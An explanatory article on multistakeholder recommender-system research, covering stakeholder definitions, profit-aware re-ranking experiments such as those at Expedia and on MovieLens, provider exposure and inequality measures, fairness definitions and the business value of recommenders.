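# Dietmar Jannach and coauthors on multistakeholder recommendation

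## Who has a stake in a recommendation, and what each wants

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as films, hotels or products, for a particular user. On a hotel booking site, it determines which hotels a traveller sees first. Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, use such a site to show how one ranked list affects parties with different interests. The traveller wants an acceptable price and a location near the city centre, which are hard to find together. The hotel chain wants to be listed even when its property suits the traveller poorly, and it may care most about promoting the hotels where it has rooms to fill. The booking site takes a percentage of each booking as commission, so it has a reason to promote hotels that pay a higher rate. It also needs travellers and hotels to keep coming back, which limits how much it can favour those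 hotels.

Multistakeholder recommendation research takes all these interests into account in building and evaluating recommender systems. *Multistakeholder Recommendation*, a 2020 survey by Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and six colleagues, sets out the field. Three of the eight worked in industry, at eBay, Expedia and Accenture. Another of the eight, Dietmar Jannach, is a professor of computer science who moved from TU Dortmund to the University of Klagenfurt, in Austria, in 2017. His university page, *Dietmar Jannach*, also lists his editorship of the journal ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems and a startup he co-founded and helped run from 2003 to 2008, which made software for interactive sales applications.

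### Why researchers looked only at the user

In the usual academic experiment, researchers start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Some cells hold a rating, such as 4 out of 5, but most are empty. The researchers hide some of the known ratings, train a model on the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden values. A common measure is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true ratings. Anyone can repeat the test, and it works the same way for books as for hotels. But the table has no data on commissions, profit margins or empty rooms, so it can represent only the interests of the people who gave the ratings.

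In *Recommendations with a Purpose* (2016), Jannach and Adomavicius reviewed 63 long papers from two years of ACM RecSys, the recommender systems conference. About 85% used at least one measure of how accurately a system predicts or ranks what users like, and about 20% used a measure closer to business, such as how often people click.

The focus on users is partly historical. Abdollahpouri and colleagues recount that the first recommender systems dealt with newsgroup posts, which had no price, or with music, films and restaurants that somebody else sold, so the people who built them had no transactions of their own to consider. The focus also rests on a sensible assumption that if a site shows people what they want, they will buy more and return, and everyone gains. The same researchers cite field studies in which personalised recommendations raised sales or clicks, and others in which irrelevant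 ones damaged trust. The assumption fails only where the parties' interests conflict, as when the hotel with the highest commission is the traveller's fourth choice.

Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, observe that platforms routinely weigh interests besides the user's but label the results "Recommended for you" and seldom discuss those other interests. They found an exception at the bottom of a Spotify help page, where the company acknowledges that the cost of content, or whether Spotify can make money from it, may influence what it recommends.

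### The case for counting other parties

Abdollahpouri and colleagues call the focus on users "entirely appropriate", since nobody would keep using a system that ignored their tastes, but they argue that a purely user-centred method leaves no room for a system's other goals. A retailer may want to feature products with a high margin, and a lending charity may want to spread loans fairly among borrowers. Commercial developers were already balancing such goals while most academics modelled only the user's side. A single average can also hide differences among users. Michael Ekstrand and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, found that some algorithms served men and women differently when recommending films.

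Much of the argument comes from the economics of multisided platforms. A traditional firm sells a product for more than it cost to make, while a multisided platform brings separate groups together and makes it easier for them to find each other and trade. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole developed the theory in 2003, calling these markets two-sided. *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Burke and Abdollahpouri, 2017) uses OpenTable, a restaurant booking site, as an example. Diners reserve for free and restaurants pay for each reservation, so economists call the diners the subsidy side.

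A business that connects two groups is in trouble if either one leaves. Etsy, an online marketplace for craft goods, has to keep its sellers as well as its buyers, so it might prefer lists that mix new sellers with established ones, even though no buyer asked for that. An accuracy score would count this mixing only as a loss. Each platform's structure depends on its niche, so Abdollahpouri and colleagues think it will be difficult to generalise from one application to the next.

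The word "stakeholder" comes from management. It seems to have arisen in the early 1960s as a play on "stockholder", a reminder that people who own no shares may still have something riding on a company's decisions. R. Edward Freeman, in the book *Strategic Management*, widened it to cover anyone who can affect a firm's objectives or whom those objectives affect. The survey's authors put recommendations where Freeman had the firm's objectives, and arrived at four definitions:

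- A recommendation stakeholder is any person or group who can influence the delivery of recommendations, or whom that delivery affects.
- A multistakeholder evaluation measures the quality of recommendations for several groups of stakeholders, as well as giving one overall figure for all users.
- A multistakeholder algorithm takes the preferences of more than one party into account when it generates recommendations, especially parties on different sides of the exchange.
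- A multistakeholder design process identifies the groups of stakeholders and consults them while the system is being designed.

A system can meet one of the last three definitions without meeting the others. A booking site could rank hotels purely for the traveller and still count how often each hotel appears. That would be a multistakeholder evaluation of an ordinary algorithm, an option Burke and colleagues recommend keeping in mind. Consultation is the least developed of the three. The survey reports only anecdotal signs that companies talk to the providers of items, and the 2025 paper cites research in which practitioners said they had little leeway for broad consultation, even where they thought it would help.

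Under the first definition, almost anyone has a stake. A food delivery service's couriers do, for example, because customers' choice of restaurants determines the couriers' routes and workload. Abdollahpouri and colleagues therefore concentrate on the three groups closest to the recommendation. Consumers receive it. Providers supply or otherwise back the recommended item, as the hotel chain does. The third party is the organisation that runs the recommender system. The survey calls it the system, though most people would call it the platform. Departments within a platform may make competing demands on the same list. Terms vary between papers, and Jannach and Bauer call the hotel a "supplier" and use "provider" for the booking site.

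### When does a ranking serve more than the user?

The word "especially" in the definition of an algorithm leaves its boundary vague. A 2019 preprint by the same eight authors offers a more exact test. Suppose the software gives every hotel *i* a score *s*(*i*) for a particular traveller, and sorts the hotels by score. The score is user-oriented if it preserves the order of the traveller's preferences:

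if the traveller prefers hotel *i* to hotel *j*, then *s*(*i*) > *s*(*j*).

A multistakeholder score does not have to rank items in the order the user prefers. If a traveller slightly prefers hotel A, but hotel B pays twice the commission, B may come first.

A site that uses commission only to break ties between hotels the traveller likes equally passes the test as user-oriented, even though it earns more that way. People tend to like variety in a list, but a site that moves a fifth near-identical hotel down the page purely for the traveller's benefit fails, because the test compares hotels only two at a time. The site can also only predict what the traveller prefers, so a ranking can pass the test based on its predictions and still get the traveller's real order wrong.

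The preprint is the more technical of the two versions. It includes formulas for ranking by commission, results on hotel searches from Expedia, and Burke and Abdollahpouri's earlier notation for classifying applications. The journal article omits all three. The notation describes a system by three letters, C for consumers, P for providers and S for the system. A design can either ignore consumers' tastes or personalise for them, and consumers can either wait for suggestions or actively search, which gives four options. Providers have the same four, making 16 combinations in all. An advertiser, for instance, plays an active part by naming a target audience.

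Platforms' interests also differ. A platform may be neutral about which items people choose. It may earn an amount that depends on those choices, as a shop does when some products carry a higher margin. Or it may pursue a target of its own, like an educational site that wants its suggestions to follow a curriculum. Burke and Abdollahpouri judged in 2017 that only two of the eight combinations that personalise for the consumer had received substantial attention, both with a neutral platform. These were the standard design, which considers only the consumer's tastes, and reciprocal recommendation, which matches people with people.

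### Online dating

On a dating site, the recommended item is a person, who also has preferences. Suggesting Ben to Anna wastes her time unless he is likely to be interested in her. RECON, a system that Luiz Pizzato and colleagues published in 2010, was the first dating recommender to use both people's preferences. It calculates how compatible two users are and recommends the people with the highest reciprocal scores. Pizzato later became one of the survey's eight authors.

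Economists had studied two-sided matching long before, but their classic model makes every match at the same moment and allows each person only one. Dating sites rarely meet either condition, because people arrive at different times and several users can see the same profile. As a result, dating sites have a problem bookshops don't: if the software shows the most attractive profiles to everybody, their owners receive more messages than they can handle and may leave. Abdollahpouri and colleagues conclude that a site should recommend such a person only when it is highly confident that interest will be mutual. The same applies to a strong candidate on a job site, whom the software could suggest for every suitable vacancy.

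A dating site's interests can conflict with those of its users. The best outcome for users is a quick match, but the business depends on people returning. A reader who enjoys a recommended book is likely to come back for another, whereas a user who finds a partner no longer needs the site, and neither does the partner. Better predictions do not remove this conflict, because they lead customers to leave sooner. The survey bases this argument on incentives alone and presents no evidence that dating sites hold back good matches.

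### Jannach's part in the work

Jannach's share of the survey is hard to determine, because its eight authors appear in alphabetical order and published no statement of who wrote what. The journal lists Robin Burke as the corresponding author of *Multistakeholder recommendation*, and Burke's 2017 paper with Himan Abdollahpouri had already divided stakeholders into consumers, providers and system. Burke and colleagues date the term "multistakeholder recommendation" to 2017, although Burke, Abdollahpouri and two others had used "multi-stakeholder" in the title of a workshop paper a year earlier.

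Six of the eight coauthors helped organise the 2017 RecSys workshop *Value-Aware and Multi-Stakeholder Recommendation*. Jannach was not an organiser, but the workshop's published summary, *VAMS 2017*, lists "Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems", a paper by Jannach and Gediminas Adomavicius. That paper is the clearest link between Jannach's own research and a particular part of the survey. It is the source of the only graph in the section on value-aware recommendation, meaning recommendation that explicitly represents and optimises the platform's own gain.

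The wider idea goes back to *Recommendations with a Purpose*, in which Jannach and Adomavicius argued that what makes a recommendation good depends on who is judging it. They proposed working down through four levels, from an overall goal to a purpose for the recommender, then a task for the software, and finally a measure. For example, a music service's goal might be higher revenue through loyal customers. The purpose of its recommender could be to keep people renewing their subscriptions, and the task could be to find artists a listener does not know but will probably like. Suitable measures would then include accuracy, the novelty of the suggestions, and the number of renewals.

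In that example the listener and the company want much the same thing. Jannach and Adomavicius also describe a shop that uses recommendations to steer people towards high-margin products. Customers who assume that the recommended products are the most relevant or most popular may keep buying things that suit them less well, and grow dissatisfied over time. However, the paper covers only the viewpoints of the consumer and the company running the recommender, while the survey includes the hotel, the seller and the artist as separate stakeholders.

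### Society and other parties

Jannach and Bauer add society to the list because they think recommendations on a large social network or news site can have effects well beyond the person reading them, for example by creating "filter bubbles", where people mostly see views like their own. Society fits the survey's broad definition of a stakeholder but is not among its three main groups. It is also harder to represent than a hotel chain, because no single person or firm can speak for all of it.

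Burke and colleagues extend the list with more specific parties. Upstream stakeholders feel the effects through the provider, and downstream stakeholders through the consumer's choice. Their hypothetical example is a music streaming service:

| Party | Example | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Songwriter | Income and recognition |
| Provider | Music label | Income, a larger market, help with planning products |
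| Platform | Streaming service | Income and loyal customers |
| Consumer | Listener | Enjoyment, wellbeing, personal development |
| Downstream | Concert venue | Income, a larger market, help with planning its schedule |

Four of the five stakeholders want to make money, but from different songs. If the service earns more by favouring popular artists, lesser-known ones lose the visibility they need to build an audience. The 2025 paper also has a category for third parties, who never interact with the recommender system directly. For a job site, a government agency that polices discrimination in hiring is a third party. The agency is in a stronger position than the songwriter or the concert venue because the platform must meet its requirements by law.

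## Ranking items for profit as well as relevance

The platform shows the consumer a single list, so it has to account for every party's interests in how it ranks the items. The simplest conflict is between the consumer and the platform. Value-aware recommendation addresses this conflict by optimising the platform's own gain alongside relevance. That gain may be clicks, sales or time spent on a site. When it is profit or margin, researchers call the approach profit-aware recommendation.

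Customers may come to distrust a list ranked by profit alone, so profit-aware methods give up some relevance to gain some profit. They differ mainly in how they balance the two.

### Changing the model or changing the list

Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe two ways to rank items for profit as well as relevance. A model learns by adjusting its internal settings to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit known behaviour, and developers can include profit in that loss. Alternatively, they can leave the model unchanged and re-rank its results, using a separate program to reorder the items after the model has sorted them by relevance.

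Re-ranking is modular. It works with whatever model a company already has, and engineers can improve or analyse each part separately. If a hotel agrees to a new commission, a re-ranker can use the new rate in the next search, whereas a model trained on the old rate needs retraining. But re-ranking adds computation every time somebody opens a page, and it relies on scores from a model trained only for relevance. Training a model for both relevance and profit avoids the extra step, but engineers have to modify each kind of model separately.

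### A simulation with invented profits

Jannach and Adomavicius (2017), in *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems*, tried re-ranking films by profit on MovieLens 1M, a public collection of a million film ratings from 1 to 5. The data contain no profits, so they gave each film a random one, drawn from a bell curve centred on $2 and limited to between $0 and $4. They predicted ratings with matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and combines the two lists to get the rating. The re-ranker then filled each user's top ten with the most profitable films whose predicted rating passed a minimum threshold.

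In one version, every user buys one film from the list. Lists ranked by relevance alone earned about $2 per user, the average profit of a film. With a threshold of 4.5, profit rose by about 50%, to $3, and accuracy fell very little. With a threshold of 4.0, profit rose by more than 80% and accuracy fell by less than 10%.

Those gains are too easy, because a user who dislikes all ten films still buys one. In another version, the chance of a purchase falls as the predicted rating falls. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, the preprint of the survey, give the formula. For a film with predicted rating *r*, the probability of purchase is

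*p* = 0.1 × exp(−1.5 × (5 − *r*)).

A film rated 5 sells 10% of the time, one rated 4.5 sells 4.7% of the time, and one rated 4 sells 2.2% of the time. If all ten films were rated 5 and each decision were independent, the chance of at least one sale would be about 65%. At an average profit of $2, that chance is worth about $1.30 per user, roughly what the simulation earned without re-ranking. Re-ranking raised profit at every threshold Jannach and Adomavicius tried, and profit peaked at a threshold near 4.5.

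Three invented films illustrate why there is a peak:

| Film | Predicted rating | Profit per sale | Chance of purchase | Expected profit when shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9 | $1 | 8.6% | 8.6 cents |
| B | 4.6 | $3 | 5.5% | 16.5 cents |
| C | 4.0 | $4 | 2.2% | 8.9 cents |

With a threshold of 4.5, only A and B are eligible, and the re-ranker ranks B first, which is the best choice of the three. If the threshold drops to 4.0, C also becomes eligible and goes first because it has the highest profit per sale, although showing it earns only about half as much as showing B. A threshold of 4.7 is too strict because it leaves only A.

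Sorting by the last column would avoid the problem. Long-Sheng Chen and colleagues proposed ranking by purchase probability times profit in 2008, and in their tests on synthetic shopping data, this raised profits without a significant loss of accuracy. The method works only if the probabilities are realistic. Multiplying profit by the predicted rating instead gives 4.9 for A, 13.8 for B and 16 for C, which again puts the wrong film first.

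Also in 2008, the marketing researcher Anand Bodapati raised a different objection, that some customers would have bought the item anyway. Suppose a recommendation raises one product's chance of purchase from 50% to 55% and another's from 1% to 11%. The first product sells more often, but the recommendation adds twice as many sales of the second. The MovieLens formula does not capture this difference because it counts every purchase as a result of the list.

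Jannach and Adomavicius acknowledge that their assumptions are highly simplified, but consider the results a strong sign of economic potential. The simulation shows that a compromise can beat both extremes when demand falls with relevance, but the dollar amounts and the best threshold depend on the assumptions. If purchases fell more steeply than the −1.5 in the formula implies, a stricter threshold would earn more. The simulation also assigns profits at random, which leaves out any link between a product's margin and its popularity that a real shop might well have.

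### Commission rates at Expedia

The preprint also describes a method tested on real hotel searches at the travel company Expedia. A booking site could rank hotels by multiplying each one's chance of being booked by the commission it would pay. Abdollahpouri and colleagues give two reasons why this tends to disappoint. Predicting the exact chance of a booking is much harder than putting hotels in a sensible order, so the multiplication carries large errors into the ranking. The two quantities also interact, because a higher price brings in more commission per booking but makes a booking less likely.

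Phong Nguyen and colleagues instead split the commission into its parts. If *u* is a hotel's relevance score, *p* its price and *m* the money the site earns from a booking, then *m*/*p* is the commission rate, and the new score is

log(*u*) + α log(*p*) + β log(*m*/*p*).

When α and β both equal 1, this gives the same order as multiplying relevance by commission. Other weights let the site treat an expensive hotel differently from one with a high commission rate. A $20 commission could be 10% of $200 or 20% of $100, and the difference in price matters a good deal to travellers. The developers fix α in advance, while the software learns β from the hotel's features and margin.

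One part of the training loss rewards moving high-commission hotels up the list, and another penalises straying from the original relevance order. The penalty uses Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings as the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs.

Four hotels ranked A, B, C, D by relevance form six pairs. If the new order is A, C, B, D, five pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Moving D to the top of the original list reverses three pairs and keeps three, so tau is 0. Reversing the whole list gives −1. The penalty is 1 minus tau, so it is 0.33 for the swap, 1 for moving D to the top, and 2 for the full reversal. Training works by small adjustments, but tau jumps whenever a pair flips, so the software uses a smooth approximation of it. A setting called γ controls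 the strength of the penalty. A high γ keeps the list close to the relevance order and limits the extra commission.

Swapping the top two hotels changes tau by the same amount as swapping the bottom two, although people pay far more attention to the top of a list. The researchers judged the finished lists by normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten places (NDCG@10), which does take position into account. In its simplest form, a relevant item counts as 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth. Dividing the total by the highest total possible gives a perfect list a score of 1. At Expedia, relevant hotels were those that people clicked or booked.

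The researchers tested their learned re-ranker on hotel searches from around the world in 2016. They compared it with business rules that Expedia had tuned through extensive A/B testing, in which different visitors see different versions of a site. Both methods raised margin by 16.7% compared with ranking by relevance alone. Relevance, measured by NDCG@10, fell by 8.7% with the business rules and 5.9% with the re-ranker, so the re-ranker lost about a third less relevance for the same gain in margin.

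The preprint is inconsistent about what the 16.7% measures. The caption of the results table presents it as a change in NDCG@10, which would mean that high-margin hotels moved nearer the top, but the text describes it as a commission percentage. In either case, the figure comes from stored searches, so it doesn't show that Expedia earned 16.7% more. The comparison may also slightly disadvantage the business rules, because Expedia had tuned them for live visitors rather than for a score on past data.

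### The wider literature

In *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), Alvise De Biasio and Nicolò Navarin, both of the University of Padua, and Jannach reviewed 135 papers on recommenders that use prices, profits and ideas from economics or marketing to make a company more profitable. They searched four databases for work published since 2000 and found 4,259 records, of which only 65 met their criteria. The other 70 papers came from reference lists, which suggests that the research is scattered.

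Profit-aware methods are one of five groups in the review. Three other groups adapt to how sensitive each customer is to price, set discounts and bundles, or aim at a customer's value over many years. The fifth uses theories of utility from economics, which can account for why somebody who has just bought a computer is unlikely to want another soon, while a dog owner will keep buying dog food.

Within the profit-aware group, the review lists 19 papers that build profit into the model and 17 that re-rank the recommendations. Many of the models suit only one kind of business. One plans routes for taxi drivers, who earn nothing while they look for a passenger, and adapting it to a shop would take major changes. The re-ranking methods are easier to transfer, and several add practical limits. One excludes items above the customer's budget, and another caps the number of sponsored items in a list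 so that the system can't fill the page with ads to raise revenue.

### Training a model on profit

De Biasio, Jannach and Navarin (2024), in *Model-based approaches to profit-aware recommendation*, built profit into three widely used kinds of model and compared the results with re-ranking. Their main change is to multiply the model's loss for each item a customer bought by that item's profit. The ordinary loss is −log(*x*), where *x* is the predicted probability of the purchase. If a model gave a probability of 0.5 to each of two items that a customer bought, the ordinary loss would be 0.69 for both. With profits of $1 and $4, the new losses are 0.69 and 2.77, so training does more to correct the prediction for the more profitable item. Items the customer did not buy count as before, so a high margin alone does not help a product nobody wants.

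They made this change to matrix factorisation and to a neural network. The third model, Bayesian Personalised Ranking, learns from pairs of items to score one the customer bought higher than one the customer did not buy. The profit of the bought item determines how much each pair counts.

The tests used three datasets. For tools and home improvement products on Amazon, the researchers assumed a profit of 20% of the price. For restaurants on the review site Yelp, they set the profit to the number of dollar signs in the price category, from one to four. Only Foodmart, a sample of supermarket transactions distributed by Microsoft, included what the shop had paid for each product, so the researchers could calculate profit by subtracting cost from price.

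Alongside NDCG, they measured what they call normalised discounted cumulative value, or NDCV. It works the same way but weights each purchased item by its profit, so a list scores well if it puts profitable items that people really bought near the top. The results for Bayesian Personalised Ranking, with lists of ten, show how much depends on the data:

| Method | Amazon NDCV | Amazon NDCG | Amazon time | Foodmart NDCV | Foodmart NDCG | Foodmart time |
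|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.0260 | 0.1291 | 4.9 s | 0.0164 | 0.1044 | 0.1 s |
| Profit in training | 0.0327 | 0.1223 | 5.0 s | 0.0215 | 0.0828 | 0.1 s |
| Re-rank by score × profit | 0.0035 | 0.0021 | 31.1 s | 0.0260 | 0.0921 | 3.0 s |
| The same, with a minimum score | 0.0210 | 0.0318 | 20.6 s | 0.0249 | 0.0912 | 2.9 s |
| Re-rank by weighted sum of score and profit | 0.0181 | 0.0740 | 30.8 s | 0.0255 | 0.0894 | 2.9 s |

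On the Amazon data, training on profit raised NDCV by 26% and lowered NDCG by only 5%. All three re-rankers did worse than the ordinary model on both measures, and multiplying score by profit made the list almost useless. Most of the 56,000 products earn little and a few earn a great deal, so a high-profit item can reach the top with a very low relevance score. The same problem put film C first when films were ranked by rating times profit.

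On Foodmart, which has only about 1,600 products, re-ranking worked better than training on profit. Multiplying each item's score by its profit raised NDCV by 59%, compared with 31% for training on profit, and reduced relevance less. For every type of model the researchers tried on Foodmart, the best re-ranker had a higher NDCV in lists of ten than the version trained on profit. These results matter because Foodmart was the only dataset with item costs.

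De Biasio and colleagues emphasise that their three models beat their own relevance-only versions on NDCV in every test, while the re-rankers did not. Relevance sometimes improved too. On Yelp, matrix factorisation trained on profit gained 11% in NDCV and 7% in NDCG. They also stress that re-ranking took about six times as long as the ordinary model on Amazon. Part of that delay comes from their setup, in which two of the re-rankers went through the entire catalogue for each user. They suggest re-ranking only the most relevant items, which would save time and keep out the least suitable expensive products. The experiments support training on profit for a large and varied catalogue, but they give a shop like Foodmart little reason to replace a re-ranker.

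### Adding the provider

The methods so far weigh the consumer's interests against the platform's. *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the provider's interests, although the platform's goal in its system, TriRec, is a fair spread of attention rather than profit. TriRec uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write and judge short sales pitches.

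For each user, a language model writes a description of every candidate item, tailored to that person's interests. It might promote a CD player to a musician for its sound quality and to an older customer for its simple controls. A second language model, which stands in for the user, reads the descriptions and scores each item from 0 to 10. A re-ranker then fills the list one position at a time, weighing that score, the item's expected clicks, and how much exposure items have already received. The researchers ruled out letting items bid for a better position because bidding would encourage exaggeration and make the final order hard to audit.

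On four public datasets, TriRec improved accuracy, fairness and the benefit to items, and the gain in accuracy was statistically significant on three. The pitches helped new items most. In a separate experiment, items with no exposure in the training data increased their share of top positions by 43.6%. Because pitches can mislead, the researchers tried limiting them to facts in the product catalogue. Strong exaggeration then fell to 0.5% on one dataset and 2% on another, and the system kept about 90% of its gain in accuracy.

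The benefit to items is partly an estimate, because the software predicts clicks from how closely an item's description matches a user's interests. The fairness measure has a more basic limitation. It sorts items into eight groups by past exposure and checks whether each group keeps the share of recommendations it had in the training data, so a system could get a perfect score by leaving popular items as far ahead as before.

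## Measuring what consumers, providers and the platform each get

NDCG and most other accuracy measures produce a score for each user, and researchers usually report the average. That average can fall even when a small group becomes much better off. In *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) simulated a film service where people could switch from a general recommender to one that specialised in romance. They used the tastes of 47,899 MovieLens users, of whom only 329 rated romance highest. In one version, the films recommended to those 329 users matched their tastes 46.5% better, while the match for everyone else became 2.4% worse, so the average over all users fell by about 2%.

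Abdollahpouri and colleagues cite studies in which algorithms served people with unusual tastes poorly, though the average didn't show it. Reporting results separately for each group of users would reveal the problem, but would still measure only what consumers get.

### What providers get

Some providers want attention, and others want customers who are likely to buy. Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose five measures:

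- Exposure is the number of places a provider's items occupy across all the recommendation lists. If *I* is the set of the provider's items and *L*ᵢ is the list for user *i*, exposure is the sum of |*I* ∩ *L*ᵢ| over all users.
- Hits are the places that hold an item the user liked or bought, according to the hidden test data.
- Reach is the number of users whose list contains at least one of the provider's items, so that |*I* ∩ *L*ᵢ| > 0.
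- Target reach counts only the users in the provider's intended audience.
- Accuracy per provider is the average score, on a measure such as prediction error, for the provider's items alone.

Suppose a booking site makes lists for three travellers. Northern and Mill each own two hotels, and Harbour owns one.

| Traveller | First place | Second place | Third place | Bookings in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
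| 1 | Northern A | Northern B | Harbour | Northern B |
| 2 | Northern A | Northern B | Harbour | Harbour |
| 3 | Mill A | Mill B | Harbour | Mill A and Mill B |

Each provider comes first on a different measure:

| Provider | Exposure | Hits | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Harbour | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Mill | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If Harbour caters for families and only traveller 2 has children, its target reach is 1. Small changes in the definition also matter. Harbour has the most exposure per hotel because it owns only one, but it is always in third place. If lower places count for less, as they do in NDCG, its exposure drops to 1.5, behind Mill's 1.63.

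A provider may learn little from its own score alone. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that an exposure of 600 means more to a provider who also knows it is the third highest on the platform.

Burke and colleagues object that the survey derived these measures without involving the stakeholders. In their example, a musician wants to build an audience, but exposure would also count recommendations to existing fans and to people who skip the song. Their alternative counts the people outside the artist's current audience who were recommended the song and played all of it, then divides by the size of the current audience. An artist with 200 fans and 30 such listeners scores 0.15. A star with a million fans and 10,000 such listeners scores only 0.01, but a star has less need to reach new listeners. The measure is hypothetical, and it does not work for an artist with no fans because it would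 divide by zero.

### How evenly providers share the exposure

Sellers who get very little from a platform may leave it, even if the average seller does well. Abdollahpouri and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the mean, variance and skewness of what each group of stakeholders gets. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Skewness shows whether the extreme cases lie above or below the mean, and is the average cubed distance divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Three invented markets with five sellers each show why the mean is not enough:

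| Market | Exposure of the five sellers | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0 | undefined |
| B | 40, 40, 40, 40, 90 | 50 | 400 | 1.5 |
| C | 60, 60, 60, 60, 10 | 50 | 400 | −1.5 |

Markets B and C have the same mean and variance, but B has one standout seller and C has one seller who may be about to leave.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, address the same problem with the generalised entropy index, a measure of inequality from welfare economics. For *M* providers with exposures *e*ⱼ and mean exposure *ē*, the index is

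GEI(α) = [1 / (*M*α(α − 1))] × Σ[(*e*ⱼ/*ē*)^α − 1].

At α = 0, where this formula would divide by zero, the index is the average of ln(*ē*/*e*ⱼ). The researcher chooses α, and the lower it is, the more weight the index gives to providers with little exposure. Markets B and C both score 0.08 at α = 2, but at α = 0, B scores 0.06 and C scores 0.18, which makes C almost three times as unequal.

Li and colleagues tested eight methods for spreading exposure more fairly, using data on video games, games on the Steam platform, and beer reviews. They tuned the methods to similar accuracy so that the comparison would mainly reflect fairness. Some methods led at every value of α they tried, but the ranking of others depended on α. In one test on the beer data, where lower scores are better, FairRec scored 0.89 and ElasticRank 1.22 at α = 0, but at α = 2 FairRec scored 1.95 and ElasticRank 1.56. FairRec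 also had the better Gini coefficient, a common single measure of inequality, which does not show this reversal.

The index can also be split exactly into inequality between groups of providers and inequality within them. On Steam, most of the inequality was within groups when the researchers grouped publishers by catalogue size, but much more of it was between groups when they used how often people had played each publisher's games.

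The beer results are weak on small providers because Li and colleagues combined all breweries with fewer than ten beers into one artificial provider. The comparison therefore does not show how each of these 614 breweries fared, although together they account for over a fifth of the beers and small providers are the most at risk of being overlooked.

### Waiting for users to arrive

In offline experiments, which use only stored data, researchers usually hide a random part of each user's history to use as test data. This suits a study of consumers because it guarantees some test data for every user. The system then makes one list of recommendations per user, as if everybody visited once at the same moment.

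Providers have to wait for users to visit. A traveller who searches every week gives a hotel many more chances to appear than one who searches once a year, but a random split counts both travellers equally. Abdollahpouri and colleagues consider it more realistic to train the system on everything before a certain date and measure what providers receive afterwards. However, some users and items first appear after that date, so the system has no training data on them.

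Li and colleagues trained on each user's earlier activity and tested on the later activity, but they still counted one list per user.

### Fairness to consumers and providers

Differences between groups may be harmless, since recommenders are meant to treat people differently. They are unfair to consumers when they amount to discrimination. The survey's example is a system that shows women credit cards with higher interest rates, regardless of their other characteristics. Abdollahpouri and colleagues list three ways to define fairness in such a case. In these definitions, *S* is the sensitive feature, here gender, and *Ŷ* is the system's prediction of a person's interest in a card. *Y* is the person's real interest, *X* is the system's other data about the person, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

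- Unconditional independence, *Ŷ* ⊥ *S*, requires the same pattern of recommendations for women and men.
- Conditional independence, *Ŷ* ⊥ *S* | *X*, requires the same pattern for women and men who are alike in other respects, such as income.
- Error independence, *Ŷ* ⊥ *S* | *Y*, requires the same pattern for women and men with the same real interest in the card.

The same recommendations can meet one definition of fairness and fail another. Suppose 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men have high incomes, and the system recommends a low-interest credit card to exactly those 90 people. It satisfies conditional independence, because it treats women and men with the same income alike, but it fails unconditional independence, because 30% of women and 60% of men see the card. If 60 people of each gender want the card, including everyone with a high income, the system also fails error independence,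 because it shows the card to half of the interested women and all of the interested men.

Conditional independence also permits discrimination by proxy when a feature in *X* is closely related to gender. Error independence avoids this only if the record of people's interest is unbiased. Random recommendations would satisfy all three definitions but be useless, so a platform has to weigh fairness against accuracy.

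Provider-side fairness concerns how the benefits of being on the platform are divided among providers. The same definitions can apply, but exposure is closer to zero-sum. The three travellers' lists have nine places in total, so Mill can gain one only if Northern or Harbour loses one. A better list for one traveller usually leaves the others no worse off, except when items are scarce. Recommending a job vacancy to one person, for example, creates competition for another.

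Clicks are less strictly zero-sum than places in a recommendation list, because a user may ignore the whole list. In 34 of 36 tests by Buhayh and colleagues, providers of mainstream items received fewer clicks when a specialised recommender ran alongside the general one. But on data from the book site Goodreads, both mainstream and specialist providers usually lost clicks.

Consumers and providers have little reason to ask for fairness to others if the system already favours them. Abdollahpouri and colleagues therefore treat fairness as a goal that the platform has to set.

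### What the platform gets

If a platform earns its money from commission, its gain could be measured as a weighted sum of hits. At $20 per booking, the four hits in the hotel example are worth $80. But the travellers made those bookings without seeing the lists, so the recommender did not earn that $80. Measuring what the recommender contributes requires a field test, such as an A/B test on live visitors.

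*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) reviews published reports of recommenders in use. Clicks are the easiest result to collect but often the least informative. At Google News, a new method raised clicks on recommendations by about 30% among fairly active users, but took those clicks from other parts of the page. Sensational headlines can also raise clicks while damaging trust. On another news site, a better algorithm raised the click rate by 35%, while changing the position and size of the recommendation box raised it by 100%.

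Some companies count only clicks that lead to further activity. YouTube counts a click if the person watches enough of the video afterwards, and eBay counts bids and purchases. These measures are closer to business value but can still mislead. In a test on a shop for mobile phone games, neither page views nor downloads reliably predicted sales, partly because some algorithms favoured games with free trials.

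Jannach and Jugovac consider sales and revenue the most informative measures. Where companies measured sales directly, recommenders typically raised them by 1% to 5%. Counting only purchases made from the recommendation list can miss part of the effect. At one online grocer, these direct purchases added 0.3% to revenue, but sales in one category rose by up to 26% as customers discovered products they had not considered. A test of a few weeks also cannot show whether customers come back.

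A platform may also want to change which products people buy. At one North American retailer, recommendations increased sales of niche products but raised sales of popular ones more, so niche products lost market share.

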